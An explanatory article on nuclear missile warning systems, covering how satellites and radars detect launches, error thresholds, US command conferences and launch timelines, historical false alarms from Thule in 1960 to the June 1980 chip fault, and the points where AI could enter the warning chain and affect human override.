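# Sensor error, false alarms and human override in AI-assisted strategic warning systems

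## How an attack warning reaches a decision-maker

A strategic warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect incoming missiles. It produces attack warnings, which are reports, based on sensor data, that someone has launched missiles at the country. Strategic intelligence, which concerns an adversary's intentions and preparations, can build up over days or months, but an attack warning has to get from a sensor to a head of state within minutes because the missiles arrive in about half an hour or less. Several times during the Cold War, the US system reported attacks that were not happening, and people in the warning chain found the mistake before anyone launched a weapon. Armed forces are now looking to artificial intelligence (AI) to help read sensor data and advise commanders, which raises the question of how well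 people will keep catching such mistakes.

Warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. The US systems have more than 250 components, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). They have to meet an "always/never" requirement, which means that crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. Neither rule prevents a launch based on a false alarm, meaning a warning of an attack that is not happening. If a president believes a false alarm and orders retaliation, the order is valid, and the codes and locks that prevent unauthorised launches would not stop it. Protection has to come earlier, in the steps that turn a sensor reading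 into a warning. Most public knowledge of those steps is about the American system, because the United States has published more about its system than other nuclear powers have about theirs.

### The sensors

The United States and Canada completed their first warning network against bombers, a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle, in 1957. By then the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which those radars could not detect. The US Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of long-range radars that it finished in 1961, and then with the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program, first launched in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the Space Force did not retire the last two of these satellites until September 2026. Their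 replacement, the Space-Based Infrared System, has been going into orbit since 2011, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a further generation in development.

A satellite of this kind detects heat. A large missile burns its motors for roughly the first four to seven minutes of flight, producing a hot plume that the satellite can detect from orbit. Once the motors stop, ground radars track the missile itself as it coasts through space. The US system relies on checking the two kinds of sensor against each other, because they measure different physical phenomena and a fault that causes a false reading in one will not necessarily cause one in the other.

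Which radars detect a missile, and how soon, depends on where it is launched. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the warning system after two false alerts in June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they wrote that satellites would report first in every case. Coastal radars called PAVE PAWS would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the BMEWS radars would pick up ICBMs several minutes after that.

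### Three tasks and two kinds of error

Turning a hot spot on the Earth into a warning involves three separate tasks. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces, defined them in a 2011 internal instruction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the definitions from the censored copy that the US government released. Newer rules may have replaced these definitions.

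Detection means distinguishing a real event, such as a missile launch, from satellites already in orbit and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the missile's direction and location whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centres, by computer link or by voice, with the who, what, when and where needed for a decision.

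The tasks can fail separately. Suppose a satellite registers a bright flare over northern Russia. If the flare is sunlight on a cloud and the system reports a launch, detection has failed. If it is a real missile on a test flight and the system projects a path to North America, discrimination has failed. Notification fails if a faulty computer sends a message about incoming missiles when the sensors have registered nothing. A better satellite could reduce detection failures but would not prevent this kind of notification failure. STRATCOM accepts that each task will produce some erroneous reports. Its staff can adjust the rate, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

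The rate is adjustable because a warning system can make two opposite errors, raising a false alarm or missing a real attack. STRATCOM judges the units that warn of shorter-range missiles on both errors. It counts a released report of a missile event that did not occur as a "false report" and an operator's failure to report a qualifying launch as a "mission failure".

The alarm threshold is the strength of evidence at which a system reports an event as an attack, and it connects the two errors. In an invented example, software scores every infrared event by its resemblance to a missile plume. Harmless events average 50 points and real launches average 80, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

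- With the threshold at 70, about 2 per cent of harmless events set off an alarm, and the system misses about 16 per cent of real launches.
- With the threshold at 60, the system misses only about 2 per cent of launches, but about 16 per cent of harmless events now set off an alarm.

Making the system more sensitive in this sense only exchanges one error for the other. To reduce both, engineers have to separate the two sets of scores further, with a sharper sensor, better software or a second source of evidence. If real launches averaged 90 points instead of 80, a threshold of 70 would keep both error rates at about 2 per cent. Hart and Goldwater reported that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without swamping the system with irrelevant events, and that finding the balance was "a continuing problem".

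Setting the threshold also requires judging which error would do more harm. Commanders in regional theatres face missiles with very short flight times, so they have chosen "assured" warning, which sends reports as fast as possible but produces more false ones. For an attack on the country itself, STRATCOM demands "unambiguous" warning. Hayes doubts that any design can depend on warning being unambiguous, since information in a real crisis is normally degraded. He also points out that regional and national warning use the same infrared satellites, so a fault in them could corrupt both at once.

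### The command posts and their conferences

In 1980 warnings went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, a joint US-Canadian body; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. Data from the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars reached all four directly. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their duty officers could compare two separate computations of a submarine missile attack. All other sensors reported only to NORAD.

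When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, the command posts began a series of formal telephone conferences, which Hart and Goldwater describe as escalating levels.

The missile display conference was the lowest-level conference, in which duty officers evaluated what the sensors had detected. These conferences were routine, and thousands took place over eighteen months. The NORAD commander ended each one by judging whether the available data showed a threat to North America.

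If a threat seemed possible, officers convened a threat assessment conference. It brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to determine the nature of the threat. Its members could also direct preliminary steps to help the forces survive, so the military could begin to react while still unsure whether the warning was true.

The missile attack conference was the highest level of conference and brought in all senior personnel, including the president. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980. According to a 1977 White House table of notifications, published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference would immediately become a missile attack conference if NORAD's confidence in the attack was medium or high.

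This is the historical ladder. The 2011 instruction refers instead to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, and the full current procedure is not public. Warning staff still assess the data first, and senior leaders join as confidence rises.

### Half an hour, minute by minute

The most detailed public timetable is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command. It follows a warning of a Russian missile attack from launch to impact. The figures are Blair's estimates as an outside expert.

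| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume and transmits the data to the warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat: no, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
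| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

On this timetable, the president hears the response options before any ground radar has confirmed the missiles. The radar evidence arrives during the deliberation, leaving little time to weigh it. Blair allows seven minutes for deliberation, which is consistent with other analysts' estimate, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Advisers may not join the call in time, and the president does not need their agreement, because under US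 law the president alone has the authority to order a launch.

These times apply to missiles launched from Russian territory, which take about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine close to the US coast might arrive in half that time. Coastal radars would confirm such a launch sooner, but if the warning moved at the pace in the table, the president would still be deliberating when the first warhead landed.

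Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those responsible for responding to it, because the two jobs call for different considerations at a moment of extreme pressure. They admitted that this was an intuition with little formal study behind it. Blair writes that STRATCOM, which presents the options for a nuclear strike, has over time taken a more central part in assessing the warning and alerting the president, which would mean that this separation has weakened.

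### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

The half-hour matters so much because of launch on warning, the option to retaliate on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to ride out the attack, absorbing the first explosions and retaliating with whatever survives. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target, so a president who waits may lose many of them, along with part of the command system. Submarines at sea are much harder to destroy, and bombers can leave their bases early, so the president can choose to wait. A false alarm is far more dangerous under launch on warning, because a country that waits will see that nothing has exploded and learn the alarm was false before it retaliates.

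Critics of the prompt option argue that the time pressure it creates could start a war by accident. Its defenders reply that the president is free to wait, that a president is unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence.

Terms for launch options are easily confused across languages. US documents usually say "launch under attack" for a launch on sensor evidence. The Congressional Research Service describes the option as firing before *most* of the attacking warheads detonate, so the launch could come after the first explosions. Soviet usage, as a former defence official explained it, distinguished three options. *Vstrechnyy udar* was a launch on warning alone. *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, which Western writers often translate as launch on warning, meant retaliation during an attack, and leaders could order it only after nuclear explosions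 on Soviet soil. *Otvetnyy udar* was retaliation after the attack. On this account, Soviet leaders would use the warning time to prepare their forces, and a false alarm alone could not have led to a launch. It is not publicly known whether Russia still follows that rule, and some of President Putin's remarks suggest a launch on warning.

### Human override and the entry of AI

Human override is a person's power to reject, cancel or halt what an automated system reports or recommends. Hart and Goldwater found that people had this power at every step of the 1980 system. Computers processed the data, but only trained personnel could direct any action in response. The strength of this check varies with circumstances. Under the 2011 instruction, operators in regional warning units had to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander could reduce that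 to one in a crisis or war.

AI can enter the chain at four points, and override means something different at each. In signal processing, a model sorts sensor readings into launches and background. An operator can refuse to pass on a launch that the model has flagged, but has nothing to reject if the model has discarded a real launch as noise. In data fusion, software merges satellite detections, radar tracks and other sources into one picture. To override it, an officer must be able to check the separate feeds and report no confidence in the merged result. The third point is intelligence summaries, which may come from outside the warning system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their view of a crisis, in which case they cannot discount its contribution. Finally, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025),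 in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments while commanders keep the final say. Override then means that the president can reject every option or wait, but with less than ten minutes to decide, that freedom depends heavily on what information the earlier steps have passed on.

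## How satellites and radars mistake harmless events for missiles

Infrared satellites measure heat radiation, and radars measure radio echoes. Neither measurement alone identifies a missile, so software and operators infer one from a signal's strength, movement and duration. They can make a detection error, reporting a launch when there was none, or a discrimination error, mistaking a real but harmless flight for a possible attack. Even a perfect sensor would detect training launches and research rockets, and someone would still have to work out where they were going and why.

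### What an infrared satellite measures

The exhaust of a large missile consists mainly of hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which radiate most strongly in narrow infrared bands at wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains why the American Defense Support Program satellites measured light in those bands. The same two gases in the cold air near the ground absorb light at these wavelengths, so sunlight reflected off the ground or a low cloud loses most of its strength as it passes down through this air and back up. The Earth therefore looks dark in these bands, and a plume above the lower atmosphere stands out.

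The air also hides the missile until it reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres. The designers accepted this delay of about one minute, in a flight lasting 25 to 30 minutes, to reduce false alarms.

Each satellite spun once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of about 6,000 detectors across the face of the Earth. Each detector recorded the light from squares roughly one kilometre wide. The system then narrowed down the readings in steps:

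1. A filter on board removed the parts of the scene that varied slowly, such as broad sunlit areas, and kept the sharp changes.
2. The satellite sent every remaining signal above a fixed threshold to the ground, whether a missile had caused it or not. This came to about half of one per cent of the data it had collected.
3. Computers compared each bright square with the same square ten seconds earlier and ten seconds later. A missile would usually have moved into another square, while most natural sources would hardly have moved.

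The signals that remained had to resemble a missile. According to Hart and Goldwater, the system compared each infrared signature, the pattern of radiation from a burning motor, with those it had recorded from earlier Soviet launches. They warned that other atmospheric and ground phenomena, which they did not name, could produce similar patterns.

Several harmless sources could look like a missile to the satellite. High clouds lie above much of the absorbing air, so the sunlight they reflect reaches the satellite with more of its strength. The aurora, which is on STRATCOM's list of background noise, is higher still, with almost no air above it to absorb its light. Wildfires and gas flares burn carbon-based fuel and so release the same hot gases as a missile, but they do not move, so the ten-second comparison should remove most of them. A jet using its afterburner, which burns extra fuel in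 the exhaust, is harder to exclude because it moves. At 400 metres per second, it would cross four squares between sweeps. The system has to distinguish it from a missile by its brightness and path, since a missile keeps climbing and accelerating.

### What a radar measures

A warning radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing, the delay gives its distance, and the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, describes how the search radars at Thule in Greenland swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A computer used the measurements from these beams to estimate the missile's path, and planners expected to predict the point of impact to within about 300 miles.

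These radars had to be far more sensitive than air-defence radars. According to *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000), air-defence radars of the time could detect an aircraft at 400 kilometres, while the prototype built in Massachusetts had to detect a target a tenth of that size at more than 4,800 kilometres. This required roughly a hundred-thousand-fold gain in sensitivity. Such a sensitive receiver also picks up faint echoes that an older radar would have missed. Meteors and the aurora can produce these echoes because they leave electrically charged gas in the upper atmosphere, which reflects radio waves. In 1957 the Air Force required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects.

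Radars can also misjudge the distance of objects beyond their intended range. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo, but it sends pulses in quick succession, so an echo from very far away arrives after many later pulses have gone out. If the equipment matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it places the object far too close.

Radars can mistake satellites and discarded rocket stages for missiles because they move at similar speeds. Radio interference can also produce a signal in the receiver when there is no object at all. At Thule, engineers set the antennas at least 600 feet apart so that they would not interfere with one another.

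### The Moon over Thule, 1960

The Thule radars began initial operation on 1 October 1960. A few days later, by most accounts, the site started sending warnings to NORAD. The warnings rose rapidly from the lowest threat level to the highest, and NORAD received automatic messages that a missile attack was coming. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* puts the number of reported missiles in the dozens.

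The radars were picking up the rising Moon. It was about 384,400 kilometres away, some eighty times the range the designers had planned for, and its echo took about two and a half seconds to return. The designers had not considered this problem. Separate tracking radars might have helped. The original plan for Thule included them, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force had postponed them to save money. Workers began building the first one that October and finished it the following July.

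Before NORAD could alert the president or the bomber force, someone at the command centre had to speak to staff at the radar site by telephone. Stone and Banner write that an Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction and asked for time to check. He switched off the transmitter covering the sector that was producing the alarms, and when the echoes stopped, he correctly concluded that they were coming from the Moon.

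The test proves less than this account suggests. It ruled out interference and a faulty receiver, which would have kept producing signals with the transmitter off. But echoes from real missiles would also have stopped, almost at once, while the Moon's would have kept arriving for another two and a half seconds. Stone and Banner do not say whether the captain noticed such a delay or how many minutes the check took.

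Stone and Banner's account, published forty years after the event, dates the alarm to 6 September 1960, before the site had begun initial operation. October is more likely, because Wright gives 5 October and *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a once-secret study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, also covers an October alarm. Accounts of the reaction differ. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described a "frantic flap" with bombers poised on their runways, but in Stone and Banner's account the captain found the answer before any alert reached the bombers. Wright found both calm and panicky versions of the story.

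The radar's contractor proposed a software test that would have removed most of the Moon echoes. An engineer from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory suggested instead changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. By the time an echo returned from the Moon, the receiver would be on another frequency and would not register it. NORAD's commander heard this proposal in January 1961, and after engineers made the change, the Moon caused no more false alarms.

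### The falling rocket stage, 1979

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, picked up a spent rocket stage in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. The system reported a missile launch and a predicted impact, and officers convened a threat assessment conference, the second of the three conference levels. Hart and Goldwater give the cause in one sentence and do not say how long the alert lasted or what ended it.

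A radar tells a missile from a satellite largely by projecting the object's path forward to see whether it meets the ground. For a satellite hundreds of kilometres up, even a short track gives a clear answer. But a rocket stage about to re-enter is already being slowed by thin air, so its path does lead to the ground, and the computer can correctly predict the fall yet mistake it for a missile launch. Operators can check the object against a catalogue of known orbits. However, drag in the upper atmosphere is hard to predict, so a satellite falling out of orbit may arrive earlier or lower than its catalogue entry indicates.

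### The Soviet satellite alarm, 1983

Soviet designers dealt with reflected sunlight by positioning their first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), to view the American missile fields edge-on. From high above northern Europe, those fields lay almost at the rim of the Earth. A missile rising from them would soon appear against black space, where very little else gives off infrared light. Sunlight reflected from the ground near the rim would have to travel a long, slanting path through the air, which would absorb some of it.

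*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the orbits that made this possible. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day on an elongated orbit, between about 600 and 39,700 kilometres up. (Forden and colleagues put the highest point at 32,000 kilometres.) Each satellite had the right view for only about six hours a day, so a continuous watch needed at least four, and the full design had nine. The Soviet military put the system on combat duty in 1982, although it was far from reliable. The satellites carried explosive charges that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had destroyed themselves before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

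Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellites' control centre near Moscow. His unit had to validate any warning before it went on to the main warning centre. Tensions were high, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. An alarm went off, and the system reported that the United States had launched an ICBM. It then reported four more launches, one after another.

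The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was close to the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the geometry and found that when the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, home of a major missile field, would have reached the Sun. Sunlight was therefore skimming over Montana almost directly towards the satellite. Any high clouds over the base would have been above most of the air that absorbs the light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but at this shallow angle they could reflect a concentrated beam to the sensor. The system would have counted new launches as one cloud after another caught the light. The base, satellite and Sun line up near the autumn equinox, and the alarm came three days after it.

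Forden and colleagues calculated the orbital geometry but only inferred the part about clouds, which they call a guess. Podvig adds that later accounts blamed software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. The two explanations fit together. The edge-on view, which the designers had chosen to keep sunlight out of the sensor, produced an unusually strong reflection on this occasion, and the software did not reject it.

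Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He later gave two reasons, and both depend on his memory, because the incident remained secret until the early 1990s. The first was that the alarm showed only five missiles, while he understood that the United States would begin a war with a massive strike. The second, according to the website Russia Matters, was that Soviet ground radars showed no sign of an attack. Petrov also believed that his superiors had rushed the satellites into service with flaws, but Forden and colleagues report this as his view of the investigation that followed, so it may not have influenced him on the night.

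Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles relied on an assumption about American strategy that the sensors could neither confirm nor refute. The radar evidence was stronger, but ground radars could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, perhaps fifteen minutes before impact. The satellites were supposed to give about thirty minutes' warning, so for roughly the first fifteen minutes the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. Forden and colleagues do not give a timeline of the alarm, so it is unclear whether Petrov decided before or after the radars could have detected an attack.

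It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. He recalled taking calls from people asking for more information, and Forden and colleagues think this suggests that the system may have passed the warnings to the General Staff automatically. In that case, others knew of the alarm, and his judgment was one input to their decision. He was under pressure to act but did not. According to press accounts that the National Security Archive cites, the military first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly and finally reprimanded him for errors in his logbook. Petrov thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat for faulty equipment.

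Programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also stationed a warning satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. It too viewed the missile fields edge-on, but from a different direction, so the Sun could not line up with both views at once.

### Real launches that looked threatening

On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of a training exercise. American sensors correctly reported the launches, but one missile produced what Hart and Goldwater call an unusual "threat fan", apparently meaning the spread of places it might reach, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. As with the Mount Hebo alert, the senators do not describe the display, how long the alert lasted or how it was resolved.

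Some uncertainty about a missile's destination is unavoidable early in its flight. While its motors are burning, the missile is still gaining speed and may still be turning, so it could land in many places. The possible destinations narrow after the motors stop, when gravity determines most of the remaining path. A system that waits until then can predict the destination much more accurately, but it leaves less warning time.

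The best-known false alarm of this kind occurred in Russia on 25 January 1995, after American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had sent out a notice on 21 December giving a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. According to the Nuclear Museum, the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. Norwegian scientists had launched more than 600 rockets since 1962, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than the earlier ones.

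Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant's flight with that of a Trident, an American submarine missile, and found that the two would have looked almost the same to a radar that could measure little more than height and speed. The Black Brant dropped its first two stages below the radar's horizon. Its third stage also burned out there but then coasted into view behind the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage climbed like a Trident on its second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar height and speed. Russia has never released official details of what its operators saw, but Forden and colleagues think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at such a sequence.

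The rocket was not obviously harmless, even though it was heading away from Russia. Its path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Petrov had reasoned in 1983 that five missiles were too few to start a war, but on this theory a single missile could start one. An operator who dismisses an alarm because it shows only a few missiles therefore has to assume that the enemy is not planning a strike of this kind.

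The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that his nuclear briefcase was activated, the only known time this has happened in response to a possible attack. Yeltsin and his advisers concluded that the rocket was moving away from Russian airspace. The Russians reportedly tracked it for about ten minutes and ended the alert when it was near its highest point. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

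Forden and colleagues think the satellites also helped Russia conclude that the rocket was not part of an attack. Oko was close to full strength in January 1995 and would have shown that no missiles had left the American missile fields. That would have made little sense if the rocket was clearing the way for them. But Oko could not detect launches from submarines at sea, so it could not rule out an attack by other Trident missiles.

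Writers disagree about how dangerous this was. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, states on a history page that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Podvig believes that others have seriously exaggerated the danger, according to Russia Matters. His own history of the warning system helps explain his view, because he argues there that the system's main task was to detect a massive attack and that it did not have to respond to isolated launches. There is good evidence that a harmless rocket set off an alert that reached the president. The claim that Russia nearly fired is much weaker, since it depends on unknown discussions among a few leaders who had several reasons to doubt the alert.

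### How often warnings needed a second look

Hart and Goldwater counted the missile display conferences, the lowest level of review, over eighteen months.

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Routine conferences rose from about four to about twelve a day, and conferences on possible threats rose from about three to more than five every two weeks. The senators do not explain the increase. Over the same eighteen months, officers convened four threat assessment conferences. Sensor data led to two of them, the Mount Hebo and Kuril alerts, and computer faults or test data led to the other two.

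The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives figures from earlier research. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences a year and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. The range for display conferences almost certainly covers only those on possible threats, because the 1979 and 1980 totals are far higher when routine conferences are included. Barrett and colleagues found little public data on how often these conferences took place, and none of the figures covers the Soviet Union or Russia. They judged the 1983 Soviet alarm roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference, and the 1995 Russian alarm to a missile attack conference, the highest level, which the United States is not known to have ever held.

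These numbers measure how often officers met to examine something, so they are a poor measure of false alarms. The routine total includes real launches that threatened nobody and conferences that officers called because staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor and it might produce odd readings. Many of the 147 conferences on possible threats may have ended as soon as someone looked at the data, so that figure is not a count of false warnings that an attack was under way. The totals also depend on how many missiles other countries tested, how sensitive the sensors were and when the rules required a conference. A rise could therefore mean worse equipment, more Soviet testing or more careful officers.

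The counts also don't show how long each doubt lasted. In their model of accidental war, Barrett and colleagues used an estimate from earlier studies, assuming that officers needed between one and six minutes on average to resolve a display conference, most likely three and a half. If that is about right, an ordinary check used up a noticeable part of the half-hour available in an ICBM attack, and a larger part of the warning time for a missile from a nearby submarine.

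## How computers and test data produce warnings no sensor gave

Two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 began with faults at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, while the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no attack. NORAD staff told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. They could only estimate this because nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980.

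### Simulated missiles on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. Somehow the simulated attack entered the live system, where it ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD's computers passed warnings on automatically, so the simulated missiles also appeared on screens at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

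Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a top-secret memorandum. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it within two weeks of the alarm under the title *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the alarm was false, so they began the procedures for a mass missile raid. A Pentagon officer convened a threat assessment conference.

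SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some sensors, and within a minute officers there saw that these data did not match NORAD's display. The infrared satellites were working but had detected no launches. The radars had found no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 approaching. The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, NORAD took eight minutes to give its own assessment that no attack was under way. NORAD concluded the opposite after eight minutes according to a National Security Archive headline, which is hard to reconcile with either account.

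By then, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, ten American and Canadian fighters had scrambled. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary on board.

Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also describes a full alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Forden and colleagues describe missile crews receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs, which could have happened without a formal order. Brown had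 reason to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret soon after the event, so his account of the orders deserves more weight than summaries written decades later.

Press reports blamed the false warning on a staff member loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running as part of the test when it reached the warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 its commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. When Senator Hart asked why NORAD was running tests on its warning computers, briefers told him the command had asked for a separate test system but had not received the money.

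The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who complained to Carter within a week that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, took the complaint more seriously and wrote that the complacency about false alerts disturbed him. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect American forces reacting to a false alarm and raise their own alert. A defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

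### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later CIA director and defence secretary. At three in the morning, Odom woke Brzezinski to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

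Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 account. Kimball, who revised his article in March 2020 after the Archive published more documents, dates it to 3 June 1980. But he still attributes the alarm to the simulated attack, which caused the November alarm.

Several details suggest June. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and according to the National Security Archive, Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call that night and found it "eerie". The figure of 2,200 also fits the June fault, which replaced zeros with 2s. But the first figure, 250, could not have come from that fault and is closer to the 200 or so submarine missiles on the November display.

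The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a third alarming night, 3 October 1979, when the Mount Hebo radar mistook a falling rocket stage for a missile and the Pentagon woke Odom. He told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, so one of them may have combined details from different nights.

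### A faulty circuit and the digit 2, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. They were put together by a communications multiplexer, a device separate from the computers that analysed the sensor data. A 46-cent chip in the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. In binary code, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one unreliable storage element would have been enough to cause the error.

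*3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), reports that a smaller version of the fault had appeared on 28 May. Displays at SAC and the alternate command centre in Maryland showed missiles, while those at NORAD and the Pentagon showed none. NORAD began analysing the fault, but it returned six days later.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered all bomber and tanker crews who were on alert to go to their aircraft and start their engines, so that they could escape if the warning was true. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Next, SAC's screens showed ICBMs, and some time later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched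 missiles. According to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the emergency command aircraft near Washington taxied into position for take-off before a Pentagon officer told its crew to hold.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference, and within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, and the numbers on the displays changed at random instead of in the sequence officers would expect in a real attack. Different command posts were also receiving very different reports, although all the reports came from NORAD.

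The alert continued after the error was recognised. The duty officer convened a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. As was normal for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. According to Budura, the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles during the conference. Judging by the times in his paper, roughly half an hour passed between the first false display and the end of the conference, about as long as an ICBM takes to arrive.

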